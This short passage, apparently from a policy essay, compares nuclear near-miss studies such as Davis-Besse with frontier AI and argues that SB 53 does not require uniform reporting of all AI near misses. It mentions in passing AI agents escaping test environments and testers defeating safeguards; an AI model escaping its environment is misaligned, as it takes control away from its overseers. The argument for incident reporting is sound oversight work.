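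Nuclear engineers have partly made up for the small number of disasters by studying near misses. Nobody died at Davis-Besse, but an inspector could measure how much metal was left. Frontier AI has near misses too, such as agents that escape from a test environment or safeguards that a tester defeats. To make these as useful to study, developers would all have to count them the same way and report every one, including those that did no damage. SB 53 doesn't require this, as the Hugging Face attack showed.
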